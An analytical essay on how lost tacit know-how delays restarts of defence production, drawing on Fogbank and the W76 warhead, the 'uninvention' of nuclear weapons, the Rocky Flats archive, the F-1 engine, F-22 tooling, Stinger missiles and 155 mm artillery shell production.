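The argument was partly about money and new weapons. Some supporters of a proposed new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, had cited the Fogbank trouble as evidence that the country could not keep refurbishing its old ones. Opponents had reason to play it down. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argued from GAO's evidence that poor planning and incompetent management contributed at least as much to the trouble as a lack of trained workers or modern facilities. Lewis also thought NNSA had managed Fogbank badly, though he rejected alarm about the deterrent as a whole.

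Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, went further and wrote that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank production some emphasis. That is hard to reconcile with Code Blue in 2007, when the agency gave Fogbank as much emphasis as it could and the engineers still missed the September deadline because they did not yet know what was wrong.

Desmond blames secrecy for much of the problem. It may well have limited how many people knew the process and how much they wrote down, but he offers no evidence of how much delay it caused. Secrecy certainly made the episode harder to follow from outside. Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) reports that when Y-12 finished its first refurbished W76 parts in August 2008, more than a year late, officials still would not confirm that Fogbank had been the problem.

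### What caused the delay

About eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank again and the first successful production, but NNSA spent only part of that time working out how to make it. For roughly the first six years, NNSA had no full-scale plant and could learn only in the pilot plant, which it stopped funding for part of that period. The new plant then operated for about two years, from around March 2006 to the spring of 2008, before it produced good material.

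NNSA had originally allowed the same two years. If the plant had opened in March 2005 and the engineers had learnt at the same speed, they would have had good Fogbank in the spring of 2007. The first warhead actually followed about half a year after good Fogbank, so the original date of September 2007 would have been just about achievable. GAO similarly noted that the plant's one-year delay matched the programme's almost exactly. The calculation assumes that engineers would have found the impurity as quickly without an emergency. They might have been slower, since Code Blue brought in people from across the weapons complex.

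NNSA had to relearn the process because the know-how had been lost, and this delayed the warhead because the plant was late. With better management, the agency might have spent the same two years finding the impurity without delaying the warhead, and few people outside the agency would have heard of Fogbank.

However, the plant was late partly because know-how had been lost. GAO thought that Y-12's lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines had made trouble more likely. The laboratories were out of practice too. Sandia LabNews reported that the refurbished W76 was the first weapon system certified for the stockpile since 1989 by Sandia, a laboratory that designs warhead components. An organisation that has made nothing new for decades can lose the ability to run a project as well as the ability to make the product. But the manager's lack of authority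 and the decision to take money from the pilot plant were ordinary management failures, which NNSA could have avoided without recovering any old knowledge.

GAO also faulted NNSA for starting work on the substitute so late. An earlier start would have given the agency more information and perhaps reassured the Navy, but it might not have produced a usable material. The same audit covered the B61 bomb, which needed another material that NNSA no longer made. The agency spent $11 million on an alternative but could not manufacture it successfully. It finished the B61 on schedule largely because the military dropped an outdated requirement, which let NNSA reuse the original material, and because it could take more of that material from bombs it was dismantling. The government also cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds.

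NNSA kept using Fogbank in the W76 and held the substitute in reserve. It delivered the last refurbished warhead in 2018. But the restart had not made the supply secure. Jacobson (2015) reported in *Purification Facility Remains Shutdown After Chemical Spill* that the Y-12 facility that produces Fogbank was shut in January 2015 after a chemical spill the previous month, and that a federal spokesman could give no date for resuming production. It took months to get the facility running again.

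## Can records replace the people who did the work?

NNSA's engineers could reconstruct a process for Fogbank from old records, but the records didn't include an impurity that nobody had noticed. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued more broadly that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented" if designers stopped working for so long that nobody was left to teach the next generation, however many documents survived. Their article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), is about an entire technology, but the same reasoning applies to any firm that closes a production line and keeps the files.

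### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi questioned the common argument that disarmament cannot last because nobody can uninvent the bomb. They accepted that explicit knowledge, once widely copied, will survive anything short of a social catastrophe. But tacit knowledge lasts only while people practise it and teach it to successors, and MacKenzie and Spinardi thought it might vanish if design and production stopped for about two generations. A state could still rebuild the weapons after that, but its engineers could not simply copy surviving drawings and examples. They would have to work much of it out again, which might be no easier than the first time.

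It can also be hard to tell whether someone has recovered a lost skill or invented a new one. Some archaeologists believe they have relearnt how Stone Age people shaped flint, but they cannot compare their technique with the original. The difference hardly matters for a flint axe, but it matters a great deal to a customer who needs the same product as before.

Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the argument, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Turning the principle into a working bomb clearly took far more work than Wigner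 expected. But the staff also wrote a great deal down, so the size of the effort is not a measure of how much of what they learnt was tacit.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. The sociologists concluded that the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. But people whose careers depended on nuclear testing had a reason to stress how much it had taught them, so their testimony alone should not settle the matter.

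However, the three-year pause in US nuclear testing that began in 1958 supports them. During the pause, the laboratories relied more on calculation, and some senior staff left. An interviewee said of the calculations that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. The calculations were explicit knowledge, perfectly preserved, but they were wrong, and the staff had come to trust them more.

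MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that even the nuclear weapons programmes that began as attempts at copying became something closer to reinvention. They were answering the objection that records might be enough, since by 1995 five countries besides the United States had carried out nuclear explosions, most with little access to anyone else's experienced staff. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also took longer than the original project and ended up with a significantly different design.

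These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union had to create an entire industry in a country ruined by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Britain had experienced people as well as explicit knowledge, because several of its scientists had worked on the American project, and it was still slower. Money and industrial capacity must account for some of the time in both countries.

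### Why a second attempt would be easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that rebuilding nuclear weapons could be easier in some respects than inventing them. Some of the necessary skill exists in related civilian and military industries, and past programmes may have been more elaborate than necessary. Above all, people would know that the task was possible. The German and Soviet governments were not convinced of this until 1945, and the Soviet Union then turned a modest research effort into a national priority within months.

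Knowing that a product once worked helps any restart, because engineers who fail can assume they made a mistake and keep looking for it. But this knowledge can also make managers overconfident, as managers at NNSA were about Fogbank.

More recent work treats uninvention as a matter of degree. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on a scale that ranks disarmament by how costly and difficult it would be to reverse. At one end a state dismantles its weapons but keeps the parts and factories, and at the other it gives up the means of production too. Ritchie points out that a weapons complex lasts only if people keep funding programmes, modernising sites, writing manuals and training recruits. If they stop, the complex becomes steadily harder to rebuild. He accepts that a state willing to do whatever rearming required would probably succeed. "Uninvented" in this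 sense means slow and expensive to rebuild, as many ordinary factories are after a long production gap.

### Did the weapons laboratories forget?

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that know-how might also disappear by accident, in a country that kept its weapons but stopped testing them. Designers with test experience would retire, and their successors would have to judge ageing weapons without that experience. A senior figure at Los Alamos imagined an inspector, twenty years later, noticing that a stored weapon had changed in appearance and calling the laboratory to ask whether it was still safe. Could the inspector rely on the answer? When 22 leading current and former members of the laboratory met in 1993, one feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons".

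More than thirty years have passed since then. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos (2007) and others have replied that the laboratories adapted by taking on a new mission of looking after existing weapons through computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports in its magazine that in September 2025 it carried out a type of materials experiment that one of its facilities had last performed in 2007. A lead scientist had been working on it since 2016. Another experiment took eight years. Staff therefore still get practice, but a young scientist might complete only a few such projects in a career.

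The original argument concerned a break of about two generations, and no such break happened, because the laboratories kept hiring, training and experimenting. Their adaptation therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it is evidence against the fear of accidental loss. However, much of the favorable evidence comes from people who work at the laboratories, and they no longer have nuclear tests that could prove them wrong.

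The laboratories' scientists went on doing related work after the Cold War, while work on Fogbank at Y-12 stopped. That seems to explain the difference between the two cases better than the quality of the records does.

### The Rocky Flats archive

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado had much better files. Starting in 1952, it made a central component for most of the warheads that the United States still has, and its staff documented the work in detail. Production ended in 1989 after the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant. According to *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020), the records went into hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault, where they were nearly forgotten. They include laboratory notebooks, welding procedures, reports and technical illustrations.

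Los Alamos now consults these records for its own production work. Jason Kritter, who runs the division that manages its weapons data, writes that the records help staff make better-informed decisions. That is believable, but Kritter does not estimate the time saved or the mistakes avoided.

Los Alamos has had difficulty finding anything in its records. The laboratory has millions of its own documents as well as those from Rocky Flats, and they were kept in separate collections. Its staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index them, so they instead built an AI search tool called Terrier, which covers more than two million documents.

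To build Terrier, the developers first interviewed weapons experts, picked out the important concepts and charted how they relate. Software then turned typed and handwritten pages into digital text. Older versions misread many pages, so the developers scanned them again with better software. Large language models now summarise each document and extract its keywords, which experts can review. A user types a question, and Terrier returns results from relevant documents rather than a general reply. It also has to check that the user has the clearance and a good enough reason to see each file.

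Terrier could save researchers a lot of searching, and it might turn up a document that nobody would have thought to request. But it works best for an organisation that still has experts. Weapons specialists supplied the first map of concepts, and the programme's manager, Tiffany Clendenin, says having people curate the documents would be better if there were time. A newcomer may not know what to ask, or may find a welding procedure without realising that the old machine behaved differently from the new one.

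Los Alamos does not treat the archive as a replacement for training. The same magazine issue stresses mentoring and deliberately passing on lessons that manuals and databases do not contain. One of its writers learnt the need for this on a small scale when she tried working in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling hazardous materials.

### Taking apart a Moon rocket engine

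The NASA engineers who studied the F-1 rocket engine around 2013 could learn from the engines as well as from documents. They removed a gas generator, the part that drives the engine's fuel pumps, from an F-1 in storage in Alabama. They took another, in almost pristine condition, from the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum. The space.com article *Blast from the Past* reports that they fired one for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013.

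They needed the hardware because the design documents left out the builders' adjustments to each engine. Slashdot's *How NASA Brought the F-1 Rocket Engine Back To Life* quotes an explanation that engineers had produced such documents under intense deadline pressure and without even basic computer aids. Coates, a senior NASA engineer quoted in *How NASA brought F-1 engine back to life*, marvelled at how well the welders had joined the parts. Some of what the welders did is visible in the metal, but a finished weld does not show how many attempts it took or what the welder watched for while making it.

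NASA's youngest engineers also had little experience with engines that burn kerosene, according to the agency's release on the tests, which Seed Daily carried as *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F1 Engine Gas Generator*. Most recent American engines they might have learnt on, including the Space Shuttle's, burned hydrogen. Taking the F-1 apart and firing its gas generator gave them some practical experience that they could not have got from reading.

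Still, NASA's engineers ran only a single component, built largely by the original workers, with new parts where necessary. They were not restarting production, and they did not show that anyone could build a complete F-1 from scratch or build a second one that performed the same way.

Coates said that a modern builder would use precision casting instead of thousands of separate welds. A single casting can remove the need for a lost skill, which makes the welders' undocumented adjustments much less important. But the cast part is a new part, and someone has to test it until the customer trusts it.

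### The F-22 in storage

Few manufacturers have prepared for a restart as carefully as Lockheed Martin did with the F-22, an American stealth fighter. The last of 187 production aircraft left the factory in December 2011. Congress had required a plan for preserving the tools so that production could resume, and RAND's *Retaining F-22A Tooling* (2011) provided one. Lockheed identified more than 30,000 jigs, fixtures and other tools. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Last Raptor*, workers wrapped them, fitted electronic tags and packed them in containers. The containers went to an army depot in the dry high desert of California.

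The company also filmed its workers to capture their tacit knowledge while they were still on the job. Aerospace Manufacturing and Design (2011) describes a library of DVDs called "smart books", which recorded details such as how to hold a tool for the best result. In its plan, RAND raised the question of whether the films would reduce the loss of learning, but nobody has found out because the line has never reopened.

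Officials gave different reasons for storing the tools. The Air Force insisted it wanted them only to maintain its existing aircraft. A defence contract official quoted in DVIDS's *Ensuring success of the F-22 Raptor* said the government should be able to ship the containers and "start production again quickly". Lockheed thought a restart would cost less than $200 million.

The Air Force later arrived at a figure about fifty times as high. It studied the cost of 194 more aircraft and sent the results to Congress in 2017. Rogoway and Trevithick (2018), in *Here's The F-22 Production Restart Study The USAF Has Kept Secret*, obtained the document under the Freedom of Information Act. It gives these costs for getting the line ready:

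| Item | Cost in 2016 dollars | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning four subsystems | $5.768 billion | 58% |
| Additional government costs | $1.498 billion | 15% |
| Requalifying sources of components and raw materials | $1.218 billion | 12% |
| Other restart costs | $1.156 billion | 12% |
| Refurbishing the tools | $228 million | 2% |
| Total | $9.869 billion | 100% |

About 95% of the stored F-22 tools were still available. Refurbishing them was the smallest cost of restarting production, though it alone came close to Lockheed's estimate for the whole restart. The largest cost was redesign. The radar and engine were out of production, the software needed work, and the Air Force added a fourth, unnamed system in case something else turned out to be obsolete. The factories had closed or switched to other aircraft, including the newer F-35, and films of skilled workers would not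 have solved any of these problems.

The Air Force estimated that the whole programme would cost a little over $50.3 billion. That total overstates the cost of lost know-how, because about four-fifths of it, $40 billion to $42 billion, was for buying the aircraft. The last 60 F-22s had cost an average of $137 million each, so 194 of them would have cost nearly $27 billion before inflation, even if the line had never closed. The lead time is better evidence of the difficulty of restarting production. The National Interest's *A New Report Reveals Why There Won't Be Any 'New' F-22 Raptors* gives a lead time of at least five years, even though the tools and instructions were in storage and the design was proven.

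Rogoway and Trevithick think the estimate was too high. They note that the study cost only about $37,000, relied mainly on RAND's earlier work and left out possible savings from using F-35 parts or suppliers. It also predicted an unusually flat learning curve, with the cost of each aircraft falling only from $216 million to $206 million over the run. The Air Force had a reason to favour a high figure because it feared that new F-22s would take money from the F-35, while Lockheed, which would have received the orders, had a reason to favour a low one. The exact total is easier to dispute than the five-year lead time or the fact that the radar and engine are obsolete.

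An earlier RAND study gives a better idea of what the lost experience itself might cost. RAND's *Ending F-22A Production* (2010) compared ways of buying another 75 aircraft, using 2008 dollars:

| Option | Stopping, idling and restarting | Average cost to build each aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the current rate | $79 million | $139 million | $13.0 billion |
| Build five a year for three years, then speed up | $111 million | $154 million | $16.0 billion |
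| Stop for two years, then restart | $513 million | $179 million | $17.0 billion |

Stopping and restarting production added $434 million in one-off costs and raised the price of every aircraft by $40 million, or $3 billion in all. Part of the price increase comes from building fewer aircraft a year at first, and part from workers and suppliers having to relearn the job. If the smart books could prevent a tenth of the increase, they would save $300 million. Filming people at work costs much less than that, so it can be worthwhile even if it preserves only a little of what they know.

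RAND also asked the main contractors about their suppliers. The contractors expected only a few to go out of business during a two-year gap, but thought that about 20% had an even chance of a problem that could make them unavailable. They worried most about whether suppliers could find skilled workers, especially those with security clearances, and keep the necessary facilities. The contractors would not let RAND ask the suppliers directly, because they thought it would complicate later price negotiations. These answers are therefore customers' guesses about other firms' know-how.

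The same study cites RAND's 1993 work on restarts, in which Birkler and colleagues found little correlation between the length of a production gap and the cost of building each unit afterwards across 11 aircraft, helicopter and missile programmes. If producers forgot at a fixed monthly rate, longer gaps should have led to higher unit costs. With only 11 programmes, other differences between them could easily have hidden a moderate effect. Another possible explanation is that what a producer keeps during the gap matters more than how long the gap lasts. RAND advised retaining a core of experienced engineers and production workers, as well as the tools, so that F-22 production could restart smoothly.

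### Getting the most out of records

Records are most useful for questions that somebody has already answered. An engineer who can look up a temperature, a supplier's name or the reason for an odd-looking joint does not have to rediscover it by experiment. Records of failures can save even more time, because the next team can avoid repeating them. A final drawing shows only the solution that worked, while laboratory notebooks like those from Rocky Flats, and interviews like the ones Rocketdyne held with the builders of the F-1, are more likely to include what went wrong.

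The value of records also depends on who reads them. A veteran can notice that a page is out of date or that an instruction leaves out a step, and can explain it to a newcomer in a few minutes. Once the veterans have gone, the newcomer discovers the problem only when a batch fails. It is therefore best to test instructions while the line is still running, by giving them to a competent person who has never done the job and watching where that person gets stuck. The laser builders Collins studied had to telephone the source laboratory when they got stuck, but a firm that restarts production after twenty years may have nobody to call.

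A new part must still be qualified even if its instructions pass this test. Old inspection results show that the old part met the specification and what a good result looks like, but the customer will still want the new part tested. Having a drawing also doesn't give a supplier a reason to reopen a line for a small order. For the F-22, the Air Force expected to spend more than five times as much on requalifying sources of parts and materials as on refurbishing its 30,000 tools.

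## Why were Stinger missiles and artillery shells slow to return to volume production?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States gave Ukraine more than 3,000 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and more than three million artillery shells, then struggled to replace them. The Army had not bought a new Stinger for about 18 years. Raytheon, which makes the missile, had to redesign parts that nobody sold any more and bring back retired workers to train new employees. Shell production had never stopped, but American plants were making about 14,000 a month and the Army wanted 100,000. The Army counted on a new factory in Texas for almost a third of that, but by March 2026 the factory had not made any acceptable parts.

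The F-22 restart never got beyond an estimate. For Stinger, Congress provided money and the Army signed a contract within about three months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the delay that followed had causes other than funding or contracting.

### A missile with only foreign buyers

The Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile for use against low-flying aircraft and drones, entered service in 1981. By 2022 the U.S. Army had full stocks, which it kept usable by replacing ageing components, and was already planning a successor. In *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, Loidolt (2025) compared four types of missile that the United States sent to Ukraine and found that the Stinger programme had started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders.

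Wes Kremer, the president of Raytheon, said in 2023 that Stinger had "been out of production for 20 years", but that was true only of American orders. Two months into the war in Ukraine, the company was still making a limited number for one foreign customer, according to Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine*. In *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*, Selinger quoted an Army spokesperson who expected output to reach 60 missiles a month by 2025. That was 50% above the rate at the time, which implies that Raytheon was making about 40 a month.

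It had probably made far fewer in most years. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes Stinger's motors, moved production from Virginia to Camden, Arkansas, in 2007. L3Harris' *Aerojet Rocketdyne’s Stinger Propulsion Contract will Support Raytheon’s Replenishment* (2024) puts the Camden plant's output since then at about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors. Every missile needs a launch motor to eject it from its tube, so Raytheon could have built an average of only about ten new missiles a month, unless it also had older motors in stock. The Virginia site had made more than 60,000 sets of motors.

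The Stinger line had thus shrunk but not closed. Foreign sales and the Army's programme to extend the life of old missiles had kept the motor plant's workers in practice. But the foreign orders may have made it easy to ignore a shortage of obsolete components. The customer was supplying many of these for its own missiles, so Raytheon could keep delivering without finding anyone to make them again. An American order for more than a thousand missiles would quickly use up the remaining parts.

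### Old parts and hand assembly

The worst parts shortage was in the seeker, the front section of the missile, which finds the target. Greg Hayes, then chief executive of Raytheon's parent company, said soon after the invasion that some components were no longer on sale and that the company would have to redesign some of the electronics. Raytheon had to redesign the Dual Detector Assembly, an infrared and ultraviolet sensor, because a part inside it was no longer made. The new sensor has to match the old one in physical form and function so that the rest of the missile can stay the same, and it has to pass a series of qualification tests. The Army told Selinger that Raytheon would use up its old sensors first and start delivering missiles with the new one in 2026.

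Workers build much of the Stinger by hand, and most of those who knew how to assemble it had retired, according to Loidolt. A source told Breaking Defense that much of Raytheon's current workforce had trained on more advanced missiles. In Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, Kremer says the company brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new ones how to build the missile from blueprints drawn up in the late 1970s, and pulled old test equipment out of warehouses.

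Kremer said that Raytheon couldn't automate the work, because that would mean redesigning the whole seeker and then taking the weapon through a long certification. Replacing one sensor with an equivalent was a smaller job, but workers would still have to fit the nose cone by hand, as workers had four decades earlier.

Kremer estimated that missiles would take about 30 months to start coming off the line, largely because of the time needed to set up the factory and train its staff. That meant the end of 2025 if he was counting from the interview in June 2023, or late 2024 if he was counting from the order. The first reading fits better with the Pentagon's expectation of deliveries in 2026.

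On that reading, the training and the new sensor would have been ready at roughly the same time. Even with experienced workers in 2022, production would have stopped once the old stock of sensors ran out, and a large supply of sensors would have sat unused until there were workers who could install them. Solving only one problem would probably have brought the large American order forward by much less time than that problem seems to account for, so it is hard to attribute a particular fraction of the delay to lost skill.

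Limited production of solid rocket motors also delayed Stinger, according to Loidolt, although Aerojet Rocketdyne clearly still knew how to make them. Such motors have few customers outside defence, and the industry had shrunk to a few suppliers making them for many different missiles.

### Have the new missiles arrived?

The Army's May 2022 Stinger order was worth about $625 million. Inside Defense reported that it covered 1,300 missiles and that work would run through June 2026. Defense One reported 1,700 missiles, but Raytheon and the Army both used the lower figure. Even 1,700 would replace only a little over half of those Ukraine eventually received.

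Hayes had hoped to reach the necessary production levels in 2023 or 2024. By December 2025, when Loidolt's study appeared, the Pentagon and Raytheon expected no deliveries from the order before mid-2026, four years after it was placed. The contract had always run until June 2026, so the Army had accepted a slow replacement from the beginning, and only part of the wait was a delay beyond the original schedule.

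Raytheon's announcements do not make clear whether the missiles arrived on time. In July 2026, a week after the contract's end date, Raytheon (2026) said that it was doubling production with European partners, but it gave neither the current rate nor the number of missiles delivered. The estimate of mid-2026 is a forecast, and the 60 a month that the Army expected by 2025 was a plan, so neither is evidence of delivery.

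Under the European plan, the German company Diehl Defence will make the guidance section and find suppliers for its components across Europe. Dutch firms will make other large assemblies, and final assembly will take place in the Netherlands. Fiorenza reports in *RTX's Raytheon and Diehl Defence sign MOU on Stinger missile co-production* that companies that later became part of Diehl made similar components from 1992 to 2002. When Raytheon and Diehl signed that earlier agreement, Raytheon aimed to at least double capacity within five years, so the July 2026 announcement does not mean that missile output will double soon.

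The Army has also placed a second large order. Army Recognition's *New US $580M Stinger order signals long-term commitment to allied air-defense resilience* describes a $578.6 million contract from September 2025 that extends production through 2031. This gives suppliers more reason to hire people and buy machines than a single batch did. But they may still hesitate. Defense Daily's *Army Plans For Stinger Replacement Shoot-Off In Next Two Years* reports that the Army plans to decide around early 2028 whether to put Stinger's replacement into production. If the replacement succeeds, a new Stinger supplier could lose its American customer in the early 2030s.

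### Shells that stayed in production

The standard American artillery shell is 155 millimetres across, and the current high-explosive version, the M795, has been in the Army's inventory since 1999. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Replenishment and Management of 155mm High Explosive Ammunition* (2024) describes the M795 as still in production, unlike its predecessor, the M107. The Army therefore had working plants, trained staff and a qualified product when the war began.

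The United States had little capacity to make artillery shells. *A Texas factory cost nearly $500 million* (White, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces were firing about 8,000 M795 shells a day. American production was 14,000 a month, so a year's output would have lasted them three weeks. Replacing three million shells at that rate would take almost 18 years, even if the U.S. Army fired none itself.

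The Pentagon's inspector general found that output of 155-millimeter shells had risen from 14,000 rounds a month to 36,000 by March 2026, but the goal had been 100,000 by October 2025 (*Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition*, 2026). DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Vandiver (2026) reports in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes that the Army spent $4.5 billion on producing the shells between February 2022 and September 2025.

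### Why metal bodies set the limit

Artillery shells are made in two main stages. A metal parts plant forges a hollow steel body and finishes it to the contract's specification. Another plant then fills the body with explosive, assembles it and packs it. Before a gun crew can fire the shell, it also needs a fuze, a propelling charge and a primer, which Louisville Public Media (2024) counts as parts of a finished round.

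The slower stage limits the output of the whole chain, so adding a second shift at an assembly plant would not help if the plant lacks shell bodies to fill. Both stages missed their targets, but the Army is expanding assembly faster. It expects to be able to assemble 140,000 rounds a month by December 2027, with new plants in Kansas and Arkansas and a modernised one in Iowa. Army Times (2026) quotes the inspector general's conclusion that metal parts are "the limiting factor" for reaching 100,000.

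Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the output of each plant that makes the bodies:

| Metal parts plant | Planned, per month | Made in March 2026 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
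| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 | 55,000 |

News coverage of the shortfall concentrated on Mesquite, which accounts for a little over half of the missing shell bodies. Even if Mesquite had opened on time and run perfectly, the Army would have had about 76,000 a month. Scranton, an old plant with experience making the M795, fell 20,000 short because of problems upgrading its equipment.

### Four figures for monthly output

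Some official figures for monthly US shell production seem to contradict each other. An Army spokesman said in 2025 that the rate was 40,000, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*. In February 2026 Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, told Congress that the Army could make 56,000, as Breaking Defense's *Army official ‘not happy’ as Mesquite facility’s 155mm production lags* reports. A month later the inspector general counted 36,000 finished rounds and 46,000 metal bodies.

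These figures probably measure different things. The two Pennsylvania plants made exactly 36,000 bodies in March 2026, and their planned capacity was exactly 56,000. Ingraham may have been quoting the American plants' planned capacity, while the inspector general reported actual output. The extra 10,000 bodies would be the Canadian plant's. This explanation rests only on the sums, and another is that some bodies could have been waiting for an assembly plant, since assembly was also behind schedule.

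The spokesman's 40,000 does not fit this pattern. It might be a rounded figure or the output of a good month. If it was an accurate average, output fell slightly between 2025 and March 2026. The best figure for judging how far the expansion had got is 36,000, because it counts finished rounds and comes from an auditor that is not responsible for meeting a production target.

Vandiver reports that the Army expected the three working plants to reach a combined capacity of 71,000 shell bodies a month by September 2026. That would nearly double the number of finished rounds if the assembly plants kept up. But the figure is a forecast of capacity, and the plants had missed earlier forecasts. Later accounts, including one from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, still use the March output.

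The date for reaching 100,000 has also moved. The spokesman in 2025 put it at mid-2026, and the inspector general gave no new date. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) reports that the Army expects to exceed the goal by the end of 2027, but the plan for that date concerns assembly capacity. For the bodies, the Army proposes to add 20,000 a month from a smaller Mesquite plant and 9,000 from other manufacturers to the 71,000, which should bring the total to 100,000 by December 2028. Under this plan, the full supply of bodies would arrive more than three years late.

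### The Mesquite plant

In November 2022, the Army gave the Mesquite work to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, which had made 155 mm shell bodies at Scranton for about 20 years. The company proposed to buy equipment designed for the older M107 shell and adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795. That equipment was available immediately, and officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines. According to the inspector general's report, as Altman quotes it, they accepted "an unproven production process" and called the project a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity".

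General Dynamics began missing milestones within seven months. The Army sent its first formal letter about the schedule in June 2023, almost a year before the plant's opening in May 2024. By mid-2025 the Army was considering taking the project away from the company, and according to a letter to the company, equipment did not meet the contract's technical requirements. In August 2025 the Army ordered work to stop for 90 days, and later extended the order until the end of April 2026. By then it had spent $469 million on the plant, equal to about a tenth of its total spending on 155 mm production up to September 2025.

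Some of the equipment came from Repkon, a Turkish company. Altman cites a Bloomberg report that General Dynamics will end its partnership with Repkon, spend $200 million of its own money and install machines from an American company. The rebuilt plant will have two lines instead of three. Ingraham said the plant would mainly supply foreign buyers, though the Army could buy from it too.

It is unclear how much of this was a loss of know-how. General Dynamics had plenty of recent experience making the shell, and its Wilkes-Barre plant was meeting its target, but that experience came from other machines. At Mesquite the company had to develop a process for unfamiliar equipment, so the staff at Scranton could not simply tell their colleagues which settings to use. Officials removed the specific technical problems from the public version of the inspector general's report. Outsiders cannot tell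 whether the machines could never have made the M795 or whether more experienced operators could have got them to work.

The case for lost know-how is stronger for the machines that make the shells. The Army's contractor turned to a Turkish supplier for specialised metal-forming equipment because "we just don't make a lot of stuff in the US anymore," the general in charge of ammunition said, as quoted by the Modern War Institute. A country can keep making shells on old machines for decades without noticing that few of its firms could still build new ones.

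The Army increased the risk by not holding a competition for Mesquite. It added the work to General Dynamics' existing contract for Scranton, where some officials had complained about the company's responsiveness, equipment maintenance and timeliness. Army Contracting Command, which signed the deal, replied that nobody had raised these concerns with it beforehand and that the Army's lawyers and senior procurement staff had approved it. A competition could have given the Army a second proposal to compare, perhaps with equipment designed for the M795, though it would have taken time and another bidder might have failed too.

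The Army had a reason to take the risk in late 2022, when Ukraine was using shells far faster than the United States could make them. The larger mistake was depending on an unproven process for 30% of the goal without a fallback. The inspector general found that as of March 2026, more than three years after the award, officials still had no plan to make the missing 30,000 shell bodies elsewhere.

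### TNT from abroad

Most of these shells also contain TNT, which the United States no longer makes. The Army's Radford plant in Virginia stopped producing it in July 1986. A small automated line there restarted in early 2005, according to the Modern War Institute, but production soon stopped. In November 2024 the Army described its TNT supply as entirely dependent on overseas sources (U.S. Army, 2024).

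One of those sources is Nitro-Chem in Poland, which has a contract worth about $310 million to supply the American military. It also sells to Ukraine, Germany, Britain and France. Europe had seven large TNT plants during the Cold War and now has only this one, so several armies that want more shells are competing for its output. In March 2026, Nitro-Chem agreed to build a second line that would double its capacity, but the line will take three to four years to build.

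The Army has hired Repkon's American subsidiary to build a new TNT plant in Graham, Kentucky, for up to $435 million. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant* reports that a contract change in June 2026 brought the funding to $404 million and set completion for February 2029. That is a little over four years after the award, close to the 48 months that the Army's then head of acquisition predicted.

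The inspector general identified metal bodies as the main constraint that held output to 36,000 rounds. Imported TNT did not limit output then, but it could if the supply of bodies more than doubles while European armies are also buying more. The United States gave up its TNT plant, but the know-how survived in Poland and elsewhere, so nobody has to rediscover the process as NNSA's engineers did with Fogbank. Most of the wait is for a factory to be designed and built. The choice of Repkon as the builder is a risk, because the company specialises in metal forming and General Dynamics decided to replace Repkon's metal-forming equipment at Mesquite.

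### Orders before the war

Soon after the invasion, the Pentagon paid for replacements of all four missiles in Loidolt's comparison, but production rose most for those it had already been buying in quantity. This may explain why some recovered faster than Stinger.

| Missile | Purchases before the invasion | Change in production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger, anti-aircraft | No US purchases for 18 years | No missiles from the 2022 order |
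| Javelin, anti-tank | Enough US and foreign orders to keep the line barely active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS, guided artillery rocket | Over 26,000 by the US and partners, 2017–2021 | Up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE, air defence | Over 1,000 by the US Army, 2015–2021 | Up more than 100% |

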